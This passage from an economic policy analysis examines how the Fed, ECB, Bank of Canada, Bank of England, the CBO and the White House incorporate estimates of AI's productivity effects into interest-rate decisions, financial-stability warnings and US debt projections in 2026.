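Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and added that some other outcome would probably prove the most accurate (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He gave no probabilities and did not say how the Fed would set interest rates in any of them. The theory gives only a partial answer. Shared and lasting growth would probably mean higher rates in the long run. The displacement scenario is the one Cook had worried about, where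 unemployment is a reason to cut rates but cuts may not reduce it. A bust would also be a reason to cut rates.

The more serious gap is inflation, which Warsh did not mention, as the Associated Press pointed out. His three cases leave out the one the committee had been discussing since June, a boom that raises demand and prices before it raises capacity. Including it would have been awkward for Warsh, who had made his name in this debate by arguing that AI lowers inflation, though he may simply have wanted to avoid hinting at the December decision. He said at Jackson Hole that he dislikes such hints.

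### Would another estimate have changed the September decision?

The committee used no published figure for AI's contribution to growth in its September decision. The minutes describe the staff's baseline forecast in words, and the staff named AI among the main reasons they considered it uncertain. The committee would almost certainly have raised the rate even if the staff had built Acemoglu's or Goldman's estimate into the baseline.

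A rough calculation shows why. The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, starts from the neutral rate and adds inflation, half of the gap between inflation and its target, and half of the percentage by which output exceeds potential. If the neutral rate is 1 per cent after inflation and output is exactly at potential, inflation of 3.7 per cent gives a rate of about 5.5 per cent, far above the 3.5 to 3.75 per cent that the Fed had before September. To justify leaving the rate there, potential output would have had to be nearly 4 per cent higher than assumed. Using core inflation of about 3.3 per cent instead, on the ground that energy shocks are temporary, would still require potential output to be close to 3 per cent higher.

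No estimate has AI adding that much by 2026. Acemoglu expects AI to raise total productivity by less than 0.7 per cent over a decade. At Goldman's estimated 1.5 points a year, AI would take about two years at full strength to add that much, and the bank expected no measurable effect on GDP until 2027. A better formula than the Taylor rule would be unlikely to close so large a shortfall, though the rule is crude and Warsh has said that the Fed cannot rely on any such formula.

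AI may still have played a part in the decision. Fed staff attributed the rise in inflation over the previous year to tariffs, energy and other costs from the war in the Middle East, and the surge in demand from the AI buildout. They did not publish how much each contributed. Energy alone would probably have kept inflation above target in September, but some participants had observed in July that prices were rising too fast even without the items that tariffs and energy affect most. Demand from AI plausibly explains part of the remainder. The money that companies were already spending on AI therefore mattered to the decision, while the ten-year productivity estimates had little to do with it.

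The estimates could matter much more for where the Fed stops raising rates. If inflation returns to 2 per cent, a rate of 3.75 to 4 per cent would be nearly 2 per cent after inflation. That would slow the economy if the neutral rate is 1 per cent, and the Fed could stop or begin to cut. If expectations about AI have raised the neutral rate to 2 per cent, the same policy would not slow the economy. Several participants said in September that the rate was not restrictive, or only mildly so. Warsh described that month's rise as the removal of "a dose of accommodation", which implies that he thought policy had been stimulating the economy.

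The committee next meets on 8 and 9 December 2026. Christopher Waller, a governor, was leaning towards a quarter-point rise and said the committee should consider half a point if inflation came in high. Two policymakers had already raised the possibility of a half-point move in October, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026). In mid-November traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise at about 96 per cent. Given current inflation, the December decision probably depends no more on AI forecasts than September's did. The disagreement over those forecasts will be harder to avoid in 2027 if inflation falls and officials have to decide whether a rate near 4 per cent is high.

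## The European Central Bank, the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England

The Fed had to judge an AI spending boom that was happening mostly in the United States. The European Central Bank, the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England set interest rates for economies that buy most of their AI from abroad. They had the same range of productivity estimates as the Fed, but much less of the boom was happening in their own economies.

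In a speech in Frankfurt on 23 March 2026, Lane said that digital investment, mainly software, computing equipment and data centres, made up about 13 per cent of all investment in the euro area in 2025, compared with about 27 per cent in the United States. But the boom still affects AI-importing countries through prices. In a bulletin of 28 July 2026, BIS staff found that demand had driven up the price of chips and other AI equipment. Exporters such as Korea and Malaysia gained, while countries expanding their digital infrastructure paid more for imports. An importer can therefore face higher costs well before AI makes its own firms more productive.

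### The ECB's adoption scenarios

ECB staff used the main inputs to Acemoglu's formula, keeping the gain per task fixed and varying the share of the economy exposed to AI and the speed at which workers adopt it. For the slow case, they used the pace at which earlier general-purpose technologies spread. For the fast case, they used the first three years of ChatGPT, as recorded in the ECB's consumer survey.

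| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Employees using AI | 40% after ten years | 26% after two years, 40% after three, then smaller increases each year |
| Share of GDP exposed | 40 or 50%, either constant or rising by ten points over the decade | the same |
| Productivity gain on exposed tasks | 40% | 40% |
| Addition to TFP growth | about 0.2 points a year | 0.3 to 0.4 points a year |

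The notes to Lane's chart list these assumptions but not the formula that combines them. Multiplying 40 per cent exposure, 40 per cent adoption and a 40 per cent gain gives 6.4 per cent over ten years, about three times the slow result. The figures fit better if the 40 per cent gain is in output per hour, which cuts the labour needed by about 29 per cent, and if labour makes up 57 per cent of the cost, as Acemoglu assumes. That gives 2.6 per cent over the decade, or 0.26 percentage points a year. The staff probably made an adjustment of this kind.

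The slow scenario has AI use reaching 40 per cent after ten years, but the ECB's survey found that 40 per cent of employees already used AI at work in 2025. Taken literally, the scenario was therefore out of date when Lane presented it. It is still worth keeping because using AI is much easier than reorganising a business around it. In a separate ECB survey of 5,000 firms, two-thirds said their employees used AI, but only 7 per cent of firms used it significantly. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as an adopter but is not 40 per cent more productive at every exposed task. The fast scenario is probably right about how quickly AI use spreads but too early in its timing of the productivity gains.

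Lane did not argue that AI called for higher or lower interest rates. He accepted that optimism about AI could raise the neutral rate, but described a way it could fall in Europe. If AI production stays in the United States, investors may move their money there, while European firms benefit from AI by paying licence fees instead of building data centres. European incomes would then rise with little extra investment at home, lowering the neutral rate. There are already signs of this, as euro area payments to owners of US intellectual property have grown fivefold in a decade and euro area investors have bought large amounts of US technology shares.

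He also doubted that households would spend AI's gains in advance, because people do not know how large the gains will be or whether they will share in them. If they learn this slowly, spending rises slowly, and inflation rises much less at first than in models where everyone foresees the future.

The ECB's estimates of the nominal neutral rate ranged from 1.75 to 2.5 per cent, and only the upper end had risen since 2024, by a quarter of a point. Lane attributed this rise to higher long-term market rates, which also reflected expected government borrowing and the ECB's smaller role in the bond market. He did not list AI among the causes. An AI effect would be difficult to detect. If the neutral rate rose one for one with growth, even the fast scenario would add only 0.3 to 0.4 points, about half the width of the range. Lane concluded that it was "prudent to follow a data-dependent approach"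 in setting rates.

Lane did not say whether the ECB's projections used any of the staff's figures, and he gave no probabilities for the scenarios. The choice between them would have mattered little to a rate decision, because slow and fast adoption differ by at most 0.2 points a year, or 0.6 per cent of output after three years. Under the Taylor rule, that much extra potential output would justify a rate about 0.3 points lower, provided spending did not rise too. Bergeaud's estimate for the euro area, 0.29 points a year, falls inside the staff's range. Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points is large enough to affect a rate decision, but it is for the United States.

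### "Measured flexibility" in Canada

The Bank of Canada's staff paper, *AI Paradox*, focuses on why gains of 15 to 60 per cent in studies of particular tasks have yet to appear in national statistics. Its explanations are slow diffusion, the cost of reorganising firms and the limits of measurement. So far, the observed effects on work are mainly changes to the tasks within existing jobs and to early-career hiring. The staff expect AI to raise potential output and reduce inflationary pressure in the long run, but are much less certain about the transition.

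In setting interest rates, the three central banks see the main difficulty as telling structural change from a temporary slowdown while it is happening. For example, unemployment might rise by a percentage point, mostly among young people. If the cause is that customers are buying less, a rate cut revives spending and firms hire again. If firms have stopped hiring juniors because AI now does the work, a cut may do little for those workers and may push up inflation, as Cook warned at the Fed. In the first year the two cases can look the same, with fewer vacancies and more graduates out of work.

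International data do not settle which case applies. BIS staff report that unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries that score high on an index of AI readiness and stayed flat in countries that score low. But the index mostly separates richer economies from poorer ones, which differ in many other ways, including how their interest rates had moved.

The Canadian staff recommend "measured flexibility". This is a sensible warning against reacting mechanically to every rise in unemployment, but it is weak guidance for a particular meeting, because cutting, holding and raising rates could all be described as flexible.

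Carolyn Rogers, a deputy governor, has been more definite about what businesses should do, urging them to adopt AI and comparing its potential to that of the internet. According to Better Dwelling's *Canada's Productivity Crisis Is The Norm, AI Gains Are Overhyped*, Douglas Porter, chief economist at the bank BMO, replied that the internet had not given Canada the lasting boost many people assume, and that AI's benefits would be much smaller than hyped. Porter's objection is a good one for forecasting, but it is weaker against Rogers's advice, because a firm can gain from AI even if the national effect is small.

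There is little in Canada to apply the test to. The staff paper does not commit the governor, Tiff Macklem, or the council that sets rates with him. Neither "measured flexibility" nor Rogers' appeal depends on a figure for AI's contribution to growth, so both would be the same under Acemoglu's estimate or Goldman's.

### How the Bank of England's rate-setters counted AI

In February 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted five to four to hold Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, at 3.75 per cent, with the minority preferring a cut to 3.5 per cent (Newsquawk's *BoE holds rates at 3.75%, as expected*). The Bank saw potential for a modest pickup in UK productivity. Asked about AI that day, the governor, Andrew Bailey, said there would be a lag between firms adopting it and any effect on productivity (Newsquawk's *BoE Governor Bailey (Q&A), asked about AI adoption's impact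 on productivity* (2026)).

Of the three central banks' decisions, the Bank of England's is the one that a different estimate of AI's effect on potential growth might most plausibly have changed, since one more vote would have produced a cut. The central projection in the Bank's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put output 0.9 per cent below potential in early 2026 and 0.2 per cent below in early 2029. If members had added another 0.2 points a year to potential growth for AI and left demand unchanged, output in early 2029 would have been 0.8 per cent below potential. That would have meant lower inflation and a stronger case for a cut.

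The case for lower rates assumes that AI raises potential output without raising demand, which is doubtful. Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, produced one of the higher estimates for the United States. In MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, he explains that consumers in the Bank's models see productivity rise, expect to be richer and start to spend more. Actual output then rises along with potential output, which removes the case for lower rates. A Bank staff paper, *Productivity and inflation dynamics* (2026), gives a more cautious account, in which the effect on inflation depends on the size and timing of the shifts in supply and demand and on how the central bank responds.

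Haskel and Lane disagree about how well households can foresee their incomes. A higher AI estimate would have made no difference in February if consumers behave as they do in Haskel's model, but it could have supported a cut for a year or two if they learn as slowly as Lane expects. Lane's assumption seems more realistic, though rising share prices can lift spending even among people with no opinion about AI.

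By November the war in the Middle East had driven up energy prices. Inflation was 3.5 per cent in September, and the Bank of England expected it to reach about 5 per cent by the middle of 2027. The committee voted eight to one to raise Bank Rate to 4 per cent, and the dissenter wanted 4.25 per cent. The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) attributes the rise to inflationary pressure still to come from energy prices and to stronger economic activity than expected.

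The same report contains the Bank's assessment of AI, which Heaton (2026) quotes at length in *Half a per cent in three years*. Firms in the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank's regular business survey, estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5 per cent over three years. The Bank took this to mean that AI had added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker since early 2024. By comparison, Bailey said in *Can AI make Cutlery*, a speech in Sheffield on 21 May 2026, that productivity had contributed about 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of UK potential supply between 1990 and 2006.

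The Bank of England attributed most of the recent improvement in productivity to weak hiring. Firms that had kept spare staff when recruitment was difficult in 2022 and 2023 stopped doing so, and higher minimum wages and payroll taxes cut low-paid jobs. Losing low-paid jobs can raise average productivity without making any worker more productive. If eight workers each produce £60 an hour and two produce £20, the average is £52. If the two less productive workers lose their jobs, the average rises to £60, but the economy produces less. A forecaster who credited that rise to AI would overestimate how fast the economy can grow.

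The survey figure is based on managers' opinions, so it needs support from other evidence. Productivity in the UK information and communication sector has picked up but not risen above its pre-pandemic average, whereas productivity in the same US sector has pulled clearly ahead. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a staff post on Bank Underground, finds that this sector, which produces the UK's AI, contributed most to productivity growth between 2023 and 2025. It also notes that computers first raised productivity in the industries that made them and only later in the industries that used them most. If AI follows the same pattern, the UK is still in the first phase, which is consistent with the small survey figure, and a second phase may or may not follow.

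The same firms expect AI to add about 0.9 points a year over the next three years, five or six times what they report so far. If the Bank had used the expected figure rather than the recent one, its forecast of potential output for late 2029 would have been more than 2 per cent higher. The November decision would almost certainly have been the same, because the energy shock was immediate, all nine members wanted a rate rise, and most of the extra capacity would have come after inflation peaked. The 0.9 points could matter a great deal in 2028, when the committee has to decide how far to cut rates.

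AI did play a small part in the decision, through its effect on economic activity. The Bank estimated that new AI activity, mostly developing and installing the technology, accounted for just under a fifth of UK growth since the start of 2026. In July the committee had judged that a weak economy would limit the effects of higher energy prices, but by November it was less confident of that. As at the Fed, firms' existing spending on AI influenced the decision more than forecasts of what AI would achieve. The British public was at least told both the recent figure and the expected one, and could see the gap between them.

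### Sintra and the BIS advice

Warsh, Bailey, Macklem and Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, discussed AI on the main panel of the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, which ended on 1 July 2026. The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026) reports that most policymakers thought it risky to ease policy in anticipation of productivity gains while demand was already running hot. Warsh said that inflation was still too high, but that Fed officials had become more open to the idea that AI would eventually lower it.

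The BIS bulletin, published four weeks later, gives the reasoning. It finds that in the median study AI adds around 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth. It warns that a central bank will keep rates too low if it overestimates the capacity AI adds or underestimates the demand, and too high if it makes the opposite mistake. Because AI also changes the neutral interest rate and the natural rate of unemployment, neither of which can be observed, the bulletin recommends a gradual approach that depends on the data.

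The median estimate in the literature is a useful summary but a poor forecast for any one country. The ECB's range of 0.2 to 0.4 points is lower, as one would expect for a region that adopts AI more slowly.

A central bank that follows the data will tend to recognise a real boom late, a weakness the BIS staff partly acknowledge by citing the productivity J-curve. At the median of 0.5 points a year, a central bank that missed the gains for three years would underestimate potential output by about 1.5 per cent. Under the Taylor rule, its rate would then be about 0.75 points too high, provided spending had not risen too. Three quarter-point cuts could correct that, but the error would be much larger if AI's effect grew quickly.

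The agreement on rates did not extend to the neutral rate. The Bank of England has said that the scale of AI financing may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. Haskel doubts that this will last, because chips may be scarce now but the supply of capital can expand. Lane thinks the European rate could fall while the American one rises. Each could be right over a different period or for a different region, so the ECB and the Fed could set quite different rates under a "data-dependent" approach even if they share a view of the technology.

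Lagarde also acknowledged that Europe lags in AI investment and in companies at the frontier, and said that Europe and the United States are "sort of hostage to each other". This dependence gives the euro area a reason to worry about American share prices as well as European productivity.

### The Bank of England's warnings about AI profits

The Bank of England has gone furthest of the three in warning that investors may have paid too much for AI. In October 2025 its staff wrote in *All chips in!* (2025) that some measures of US share valuations were close to their dot-com peak. They thought AI's economic impact might justify those prices, but that this was uncertain. A few weeks later the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI was more likely than not to be the next big source of productivity growth, but that there could still be a bubble (The Star's *BoE's Bailey* (2025)).

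The two statements are compatible because share prices depend on the profits of particular companies, while productivity depends on how everyone uses those companies' products. If competition drives down the price of AI services, the businesses that buy them keep most of the gain, and the companies that borrowed to build data centres may not earn enough to repay their lenders. Even Goldman's estimate could therefore prove right during a stock market crash. The gains may also come too late for borrowers to make payments due on fixed dates. Bailey said in Sheffield that how quickly AI would show up in productivity was "an open question" (Bruce, 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*).

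The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, publishes its assessment twice a year. According to Hedgeweek, the July 2026 edition said that successful AI investment depends on firms using the technology profitably, infrastructure continuing to grow and finance remaining available. The next edition, on 26 November, concentrated on finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI funding as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular funding arises, for example, when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, so that one company's spending supports another's sales and both look healthier than they would alone.

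Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud-computing companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That was over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceeded $4 trillion, and the Bank expected financing needs to grow again in 2027.

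In the week before the report, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, some of which they soon regained. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but it did not spread far. The Bank is concerned that larger losses on shares would force the same investors to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people and governments with no stake in AI.

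The Bank of England's actions were milder than its language. The committee had kept its countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks hold in good times to absorb losses in bad ones, at 2 per cent, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). Alongside the November warning, the Bank announced lower capital requirements for banks, which could expand lending by £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026).

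Relaxing the rules for banks while warning about AI debt looks inconsistent. The Bank argues that British banks have proved resilient and that most of the AI risk sits in bond markets, private credit funds and American shares, which capital rules for British banks barely affect. But banks also lend to the hedge funds that the committee worries about, and the same report acknowledges that a severe shock could reach banks through those loans. The looser rules may still be justified, but they make the stress test results more important.

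In a stress test, financial firms work out how they would fare in an imagined crisis. In June 2026 the Bank of England published the scenario for its test of private markets, in which funds lend to and invest in companies outside the stock exchange. Forty-six firms agreed to take part, and the Bank plans a final report in 2027 (The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026)). The firms include Apollo, Blackstone and BlackRock. According to now Finance's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試* (2026), the scenario has interest rates rising to 7 per cent and UK shares falling 35 per cent in a five-year global downturn, along with several shocks related to AI. One of these is a fall in the value of AI companies that also holds back the technology's development (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)). The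 test will show whether private markets can survive a general crisis that includes an AI slump, but because the shocks all happen at once, it will be difficult to tell how much of the damage came from AI.

The Bank will also include advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test covers cyberattacks and interrupted services, not whether AI companies will make the profits investors expect. Officials were considering a system-wide test devoted to AI for the Bank's next exercise, but had not decided as of October. Such a test would need explicit assumptions about how far and how fast AI revenues might fall short of expectations.

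## The US budget: the Congressional Budget Office and the White House

A central bank that misjudges AI can change its interest rate a few weeks later, but the US Congress counts the cost of most laws over ten years. Over that period, a tenth of a percentage point in annual growth can add up to hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which is Congress's official forecaster, expected AI to add only a tenth of a point to annual growth. The White House expected the economy to grow by 3 per cent a year, 1.2 points faster than the CBO did.

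### How Congress counts the cost of a law

Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget figures. Phillip Swagel directs it. The CBO regularly publishes a baseline, which projects federal revenue, spending and debt for the current year and the next ten if current laws generally stay the same. If a tax break is due to expire, the CBO assumes it will. For example, taxpayers could deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes in 2025, but the limit drops to $10,000 after 2029. The baseline therefore includes more tax revenue from 2030, regardless of how likely Congress is to extend the higher limit.

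When a committee puts forward a bill, the CBO estimates how far it would move revenue and spending away from the baseline. That difference is the bill's official cost, which House and Senate budget rules refer to. Congress can waive those rules or pass an expensive law anyway, but arguments about whether the country can afford a law usually start from the CBO's number. According to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025), a presentation by a CBO economist, the agency produces its economic forecast mainly for use in these budget projections and bill estimates.

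A higher forecast of AI's economic effects makes the debt look smaller, but it has limited influence on the estimated cost of a bill and can make tax cuts look slightly more expensive. A conventional estimate holds the size of the economy fixed, as the CBO (2026) did in July 2025 for that year's main tax law, when it left out both economic feedback and interest. AI's contribution is then included both with and without the bill, so most of it cancels. On the CBO's figures, a tax cut worth 1 per cent of GDP would cost about $470 billion in 2036, or about $540 billion if AI had made the economy 15 per cent larger.

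### Where the tenth of a point comes from

In February 2026, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projected that the annual deficit would grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036. Federal debt held by the public would rise from 101 to 120 per cent of GDP, above the previous record of 106 per cent in 1946. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projected that economic growth would average 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036.

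Within that forecast, AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy. Faster TFP growth also encourages firms to invest, so output is about 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the CBO has published no AI figure for later years, although it projects the debt thirty years ahead. Douglas Elmendorf is a former director of the CBO.

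The CBO starts from a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years, then adds the effects of policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period. The average already includes the gains from earlier software, the internet and smartphones, so the 0.1 points stand for what AI adds to the usual pace of innovation. Acemoglu and Arnon instead estimate the whole gain from AI on the tasks it affects. The two kinds of estimate would match only if AI took nothing away from other sources of progress. Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years even though several major technologies arrived in that time. If AI mostly takes over from older technologies as their contributions to growth fade, a small addition to the trend is reasonable.

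Even so, 0.1 looks low. The CBO (2026) states that its projections are meant to "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes", but its AI figure is near the bottom of the published estimates, close to Acemoglu's and Arnon's, and about a fifth of the median in the BIS survey. The low overall growth forecast has more to do with the labour supply than with AI. The CBO (2026) expects AI to speed up productivity growth, but expects an ageing population to keep the labour supply growing slowly. Lower immigration slows it further.

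Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, criticises the forecast for the opposite reason, because he thinks it is premature to assume even a small AI boom. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his paper, reports that the February baseline was the first to contain a specific AI assumption. US labour productivity growth had risen from 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 per cent since 2022, which Luck attributes to firms shedding workers they had hoarded during the pandemic. He compared industries and found that hoarding explained the gains, while none of six measures of AI exposure did. He also cites a San Francisco Fed series, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, in which TFP grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by 2.5 per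 cent.

Luck calculates that the government will have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the hoarding effect disappears. He also estimates that each 0.1 percentage point of labour productivity growth is worth about $300 billion over the same period. The extra borrowing therefore corresponds to about 0.7 points of growth, seven times the amount the CBO attributes to AI. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the recent improvement, but most of the risk to the budget comes from the part of the productivity forecast unrelated to AI.

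The CBO described its projections as "highly uncertain" and published ranges. It gave a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. Its range for average nominal growth (before removing inflation) from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036 was 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. Replacing the CBO's AI figure with Goldman's 1.5 would change the projection by 1.4 points, less than the 2.4-point width of that range, so almost every conventional estimate of AI's effect fits inside the published uncertainty. But the ranges combine every possible source of error, so a member of Congress could not tell from them how much of the uncertainty came from AI.

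The biggest budget revision of 2026 came from a court ruling on tariffs, not from AI. On 20 February the Supreme Court struck down much of President Trump's tariff programme, and by August the CBO had raised its estimate of the year's deficit to $2.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). It expected tariffs to bring in $250 billion less in 2026 than it had previously forecast, which is almost as much as its AI assumption is worth over ten years.

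On 8 October Swagel told a Minneapolis Fed conference that the CBO had detected an increase in total factor productivity growth and that its next forecasts, due early in 2027, would include its views on AI. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026) reports that Swagel expected stronger growth, but not enough to stabilise the debt.

### The administration's 3 per cent

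The administration expects growth of 3.0 per cent a year, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. Over ten years, growth of 3 per cent instead of 1.8 would make the economy about 12 per cent larger. To supply the whole difference, AI would have to add about 1.3 points a year, which is the top of the OECD's range for the United States and not far below Goldman's figure. The White House also expects gains from deregulation and from its 2025 tax law. The first chapter of its annual economic report covers the law's effects on GDP, wages and debt (Council of Economic Advisers, *2026 Economic Report of the President Released*, 2026).

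In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), named after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council argues that AI could open a similar gap and that the United States, which leads in AI investment and performance, can widen its lead by building infrastructure and removing regulation. According to TechForge (2026), the Council estimates, as evidence that this has begun, that AI investment raised US GDP by 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and it compares this spending with the building of the railways.

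The investment figure is weak support for a forecast of faster productivity growth, because a new data centre counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later makes money with it. The historical comparison supports the direction of the forecast better than its speed, since the Industrial Revolution took decades to raise Britain's growth rate noticeably. The Council's own range is also very wide. Newsquawk's *White House posts AI and the great divergence study* reports that AI could raise GDP by anything from 1 to more than 45 per cent. The bottom of that range matches the CBO's estimate for 2036. The range is compatible with both 3 per cent growth and 1.8 per cent, so it cannot justify choosing one over the other for a budget.

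Officials have nonetheless treated faster growth as the answer to the debt. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), The Irish Times' reprint of an August Financial Times column, described a White House team that expected deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" to bring lower inflation, higher growth and falling debt. The administration based its demands for lower interest rates on the same expectation. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Texas, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." The economy had grown at a rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of that year, and optimistic Wall Street forecasts were for 2.5 per cent over the whole year.

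The administration has an argument against the CBO's method, because a 25-year average responds slowly when the economy changes, as it would have at the start of the computer boom in the 1990s. Swagel's remarks in October suggest that the CBO now thinks its February figure was too low. But even if that figure was too low by a few tenths of a point, it would not follow that the right one is 1.2 points higher.

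### From productivity growth to debt

The CBO projects revenue of $8.3 trillion and GDP of about $46.7 trillion in 2036. By a rough calculation, if productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly than the CBO expects from 2027, the economy is 1 per cent smaller in 2036 and revenue is about $83 billion lower. The shortfall grows from about $6 billion in 2027 and totals about $410 billion over ten years. Slower growth also reduces some spending, because the Social Security pensions of new retirees depend on wages, and it tends to lower interest rates. Luck's $300 billion is therefore plausible as the net effect on deficits.

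Two other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The abstract of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (April 2026) describes four scenarios in which the economy does worse than forecast. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion over 2027–2036. Luck's ratio gives $450 billion for an average effect of 0.15 points a year, which is close to Arnon's estimate of $400 billion.

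Scaling that ratio gives estimates of the debt in 2036 under different assumptions about AI, with everything else as in the CBO's baseline.

| AI's addition to annual growth | Ten-year deficits compared with the CBO's | GDP in 2036 | Debt in 2036 | Debt as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3 trillion larger | $46.2 trillion | $56.5 trillion | 122% |
| 0.1 points (the CBO's figure) | the same | $46.7 trillion | $56.2 trillion | 120% |
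| 0.5 points | $1.2 trillion smaller | $48.6 trillion | $55.0 trillion | 113% |
| 1.3 points (total growth of 3%) | $3.6 trillion smaller | $52.5 trillion | $52.6 trillion | 100% |
| 1.5 points | $4.2 trillion smaller | $53.6 trillion | $52.0 trillion | 97% |

If AI adds 0.5 points a year to growth, debt still rises as a share of GDP, but more slowly. Bessent's 3 per cent growth would hold debt at about its present share of GDP rather than reduce it. Most of the improvement in the ratio comes from a larger economy rather than less borrowing. In the 1.5-point case, the debt in dollars is only 7 per cent below the CBO's projection.

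These figures are probably too favourable, especially in the lower rows. They assume that AI has its full effect from 2027, which neither Arnon nor Goldman expects. The scaling also leaves out three factors that grow with the size of the boom.

**Interest rates.** The CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, for the reasons Musalem gave at the Fed. In the last row of the table, rates would be about 1.4 points higher. Once the Treasury had refinanced all its debt at those rates, it would owe about $730 billion a year in extra interest, compared with about $1.2 trillion in extra revenue in 2036. The February forecast, the first baseline to include an AI boost, already contained a small version of this effect. The CBO gave two reasons why interest rates would stay above their average of the past decade: faster productivity growth and the size of the debt. According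 to the American Action Forum (2026), a conservative policy institute, changes in the economic forecast together added $704 billion to projected deficits, because net interest went up by $938 billion.

Swagel added that debt pushes up interest rates by about 0.015 percentage points for each percentage point of GDP by which it rises. An increase from 101 to 120 per cent of GDP would add about 0.3 points to rates, which would widen the deficit and add further to the debt.

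Dynan and colleagues adapted the CBO's long-term scenarios to estimate the effect of an extra 0.5 points of total factor productivity growth over thirty years. Debt in 2056 would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175 per cent in the CBO's projection. Of those points, 2 come from higher revenue as a share of GDP, 7 from a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and 30 from programme spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment rise with prices instead of wages, and the budgets that Congress sets each year, such as those for defence, science and transport, shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 per cent of GDP, or to 4.0 per cent on the CBO's assumptions.

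Congress probably would not let this happen. Most of these categories have shown no trend as a share of GDP for decades, because lawmakers spend more, or cut taxes, as the country gets richer. Dynan and colleagues conclude that the improvement may be partly illusory, which seems to be the most important weakness in any claim that AI will fix the debt.

It also explains why people who agree on the arithmetic disagree on how much growth is needed. Suppose debt and GDP are both 100, the government borrows 2.6 to cover the gap between its revenue and its programmes, and interest on the debt costs 4.5. Debt grows by 7.1, so GDP must grow by 7.1 per cent, before removing inflation, to keep the ratio steady. In general, when debt equals a year's GDP,

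growth needed = interest rate + deficit excluding interest (as a share of GDP)

With interest rates of 4 to 5 per cent, Swagel calculated that growth would need to be 7 to 8 per cent, or 5 to 6 per cent after inflation. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* used a lower inflation-adjusted interest rate than Swagel's, 1.4 per cent, and got 4 per cent. Arnon's colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania estimated 3.5 to 4 per cent. The formula holds the deficit excluding interest fixed as a share of GDP, which is roughly what happens if Congress spends the extra revenue from growth. In the table, 3 per cent is enough only because spending stays close to the baseline while revenue grows, and because interest rates do not respond to the faster growth.

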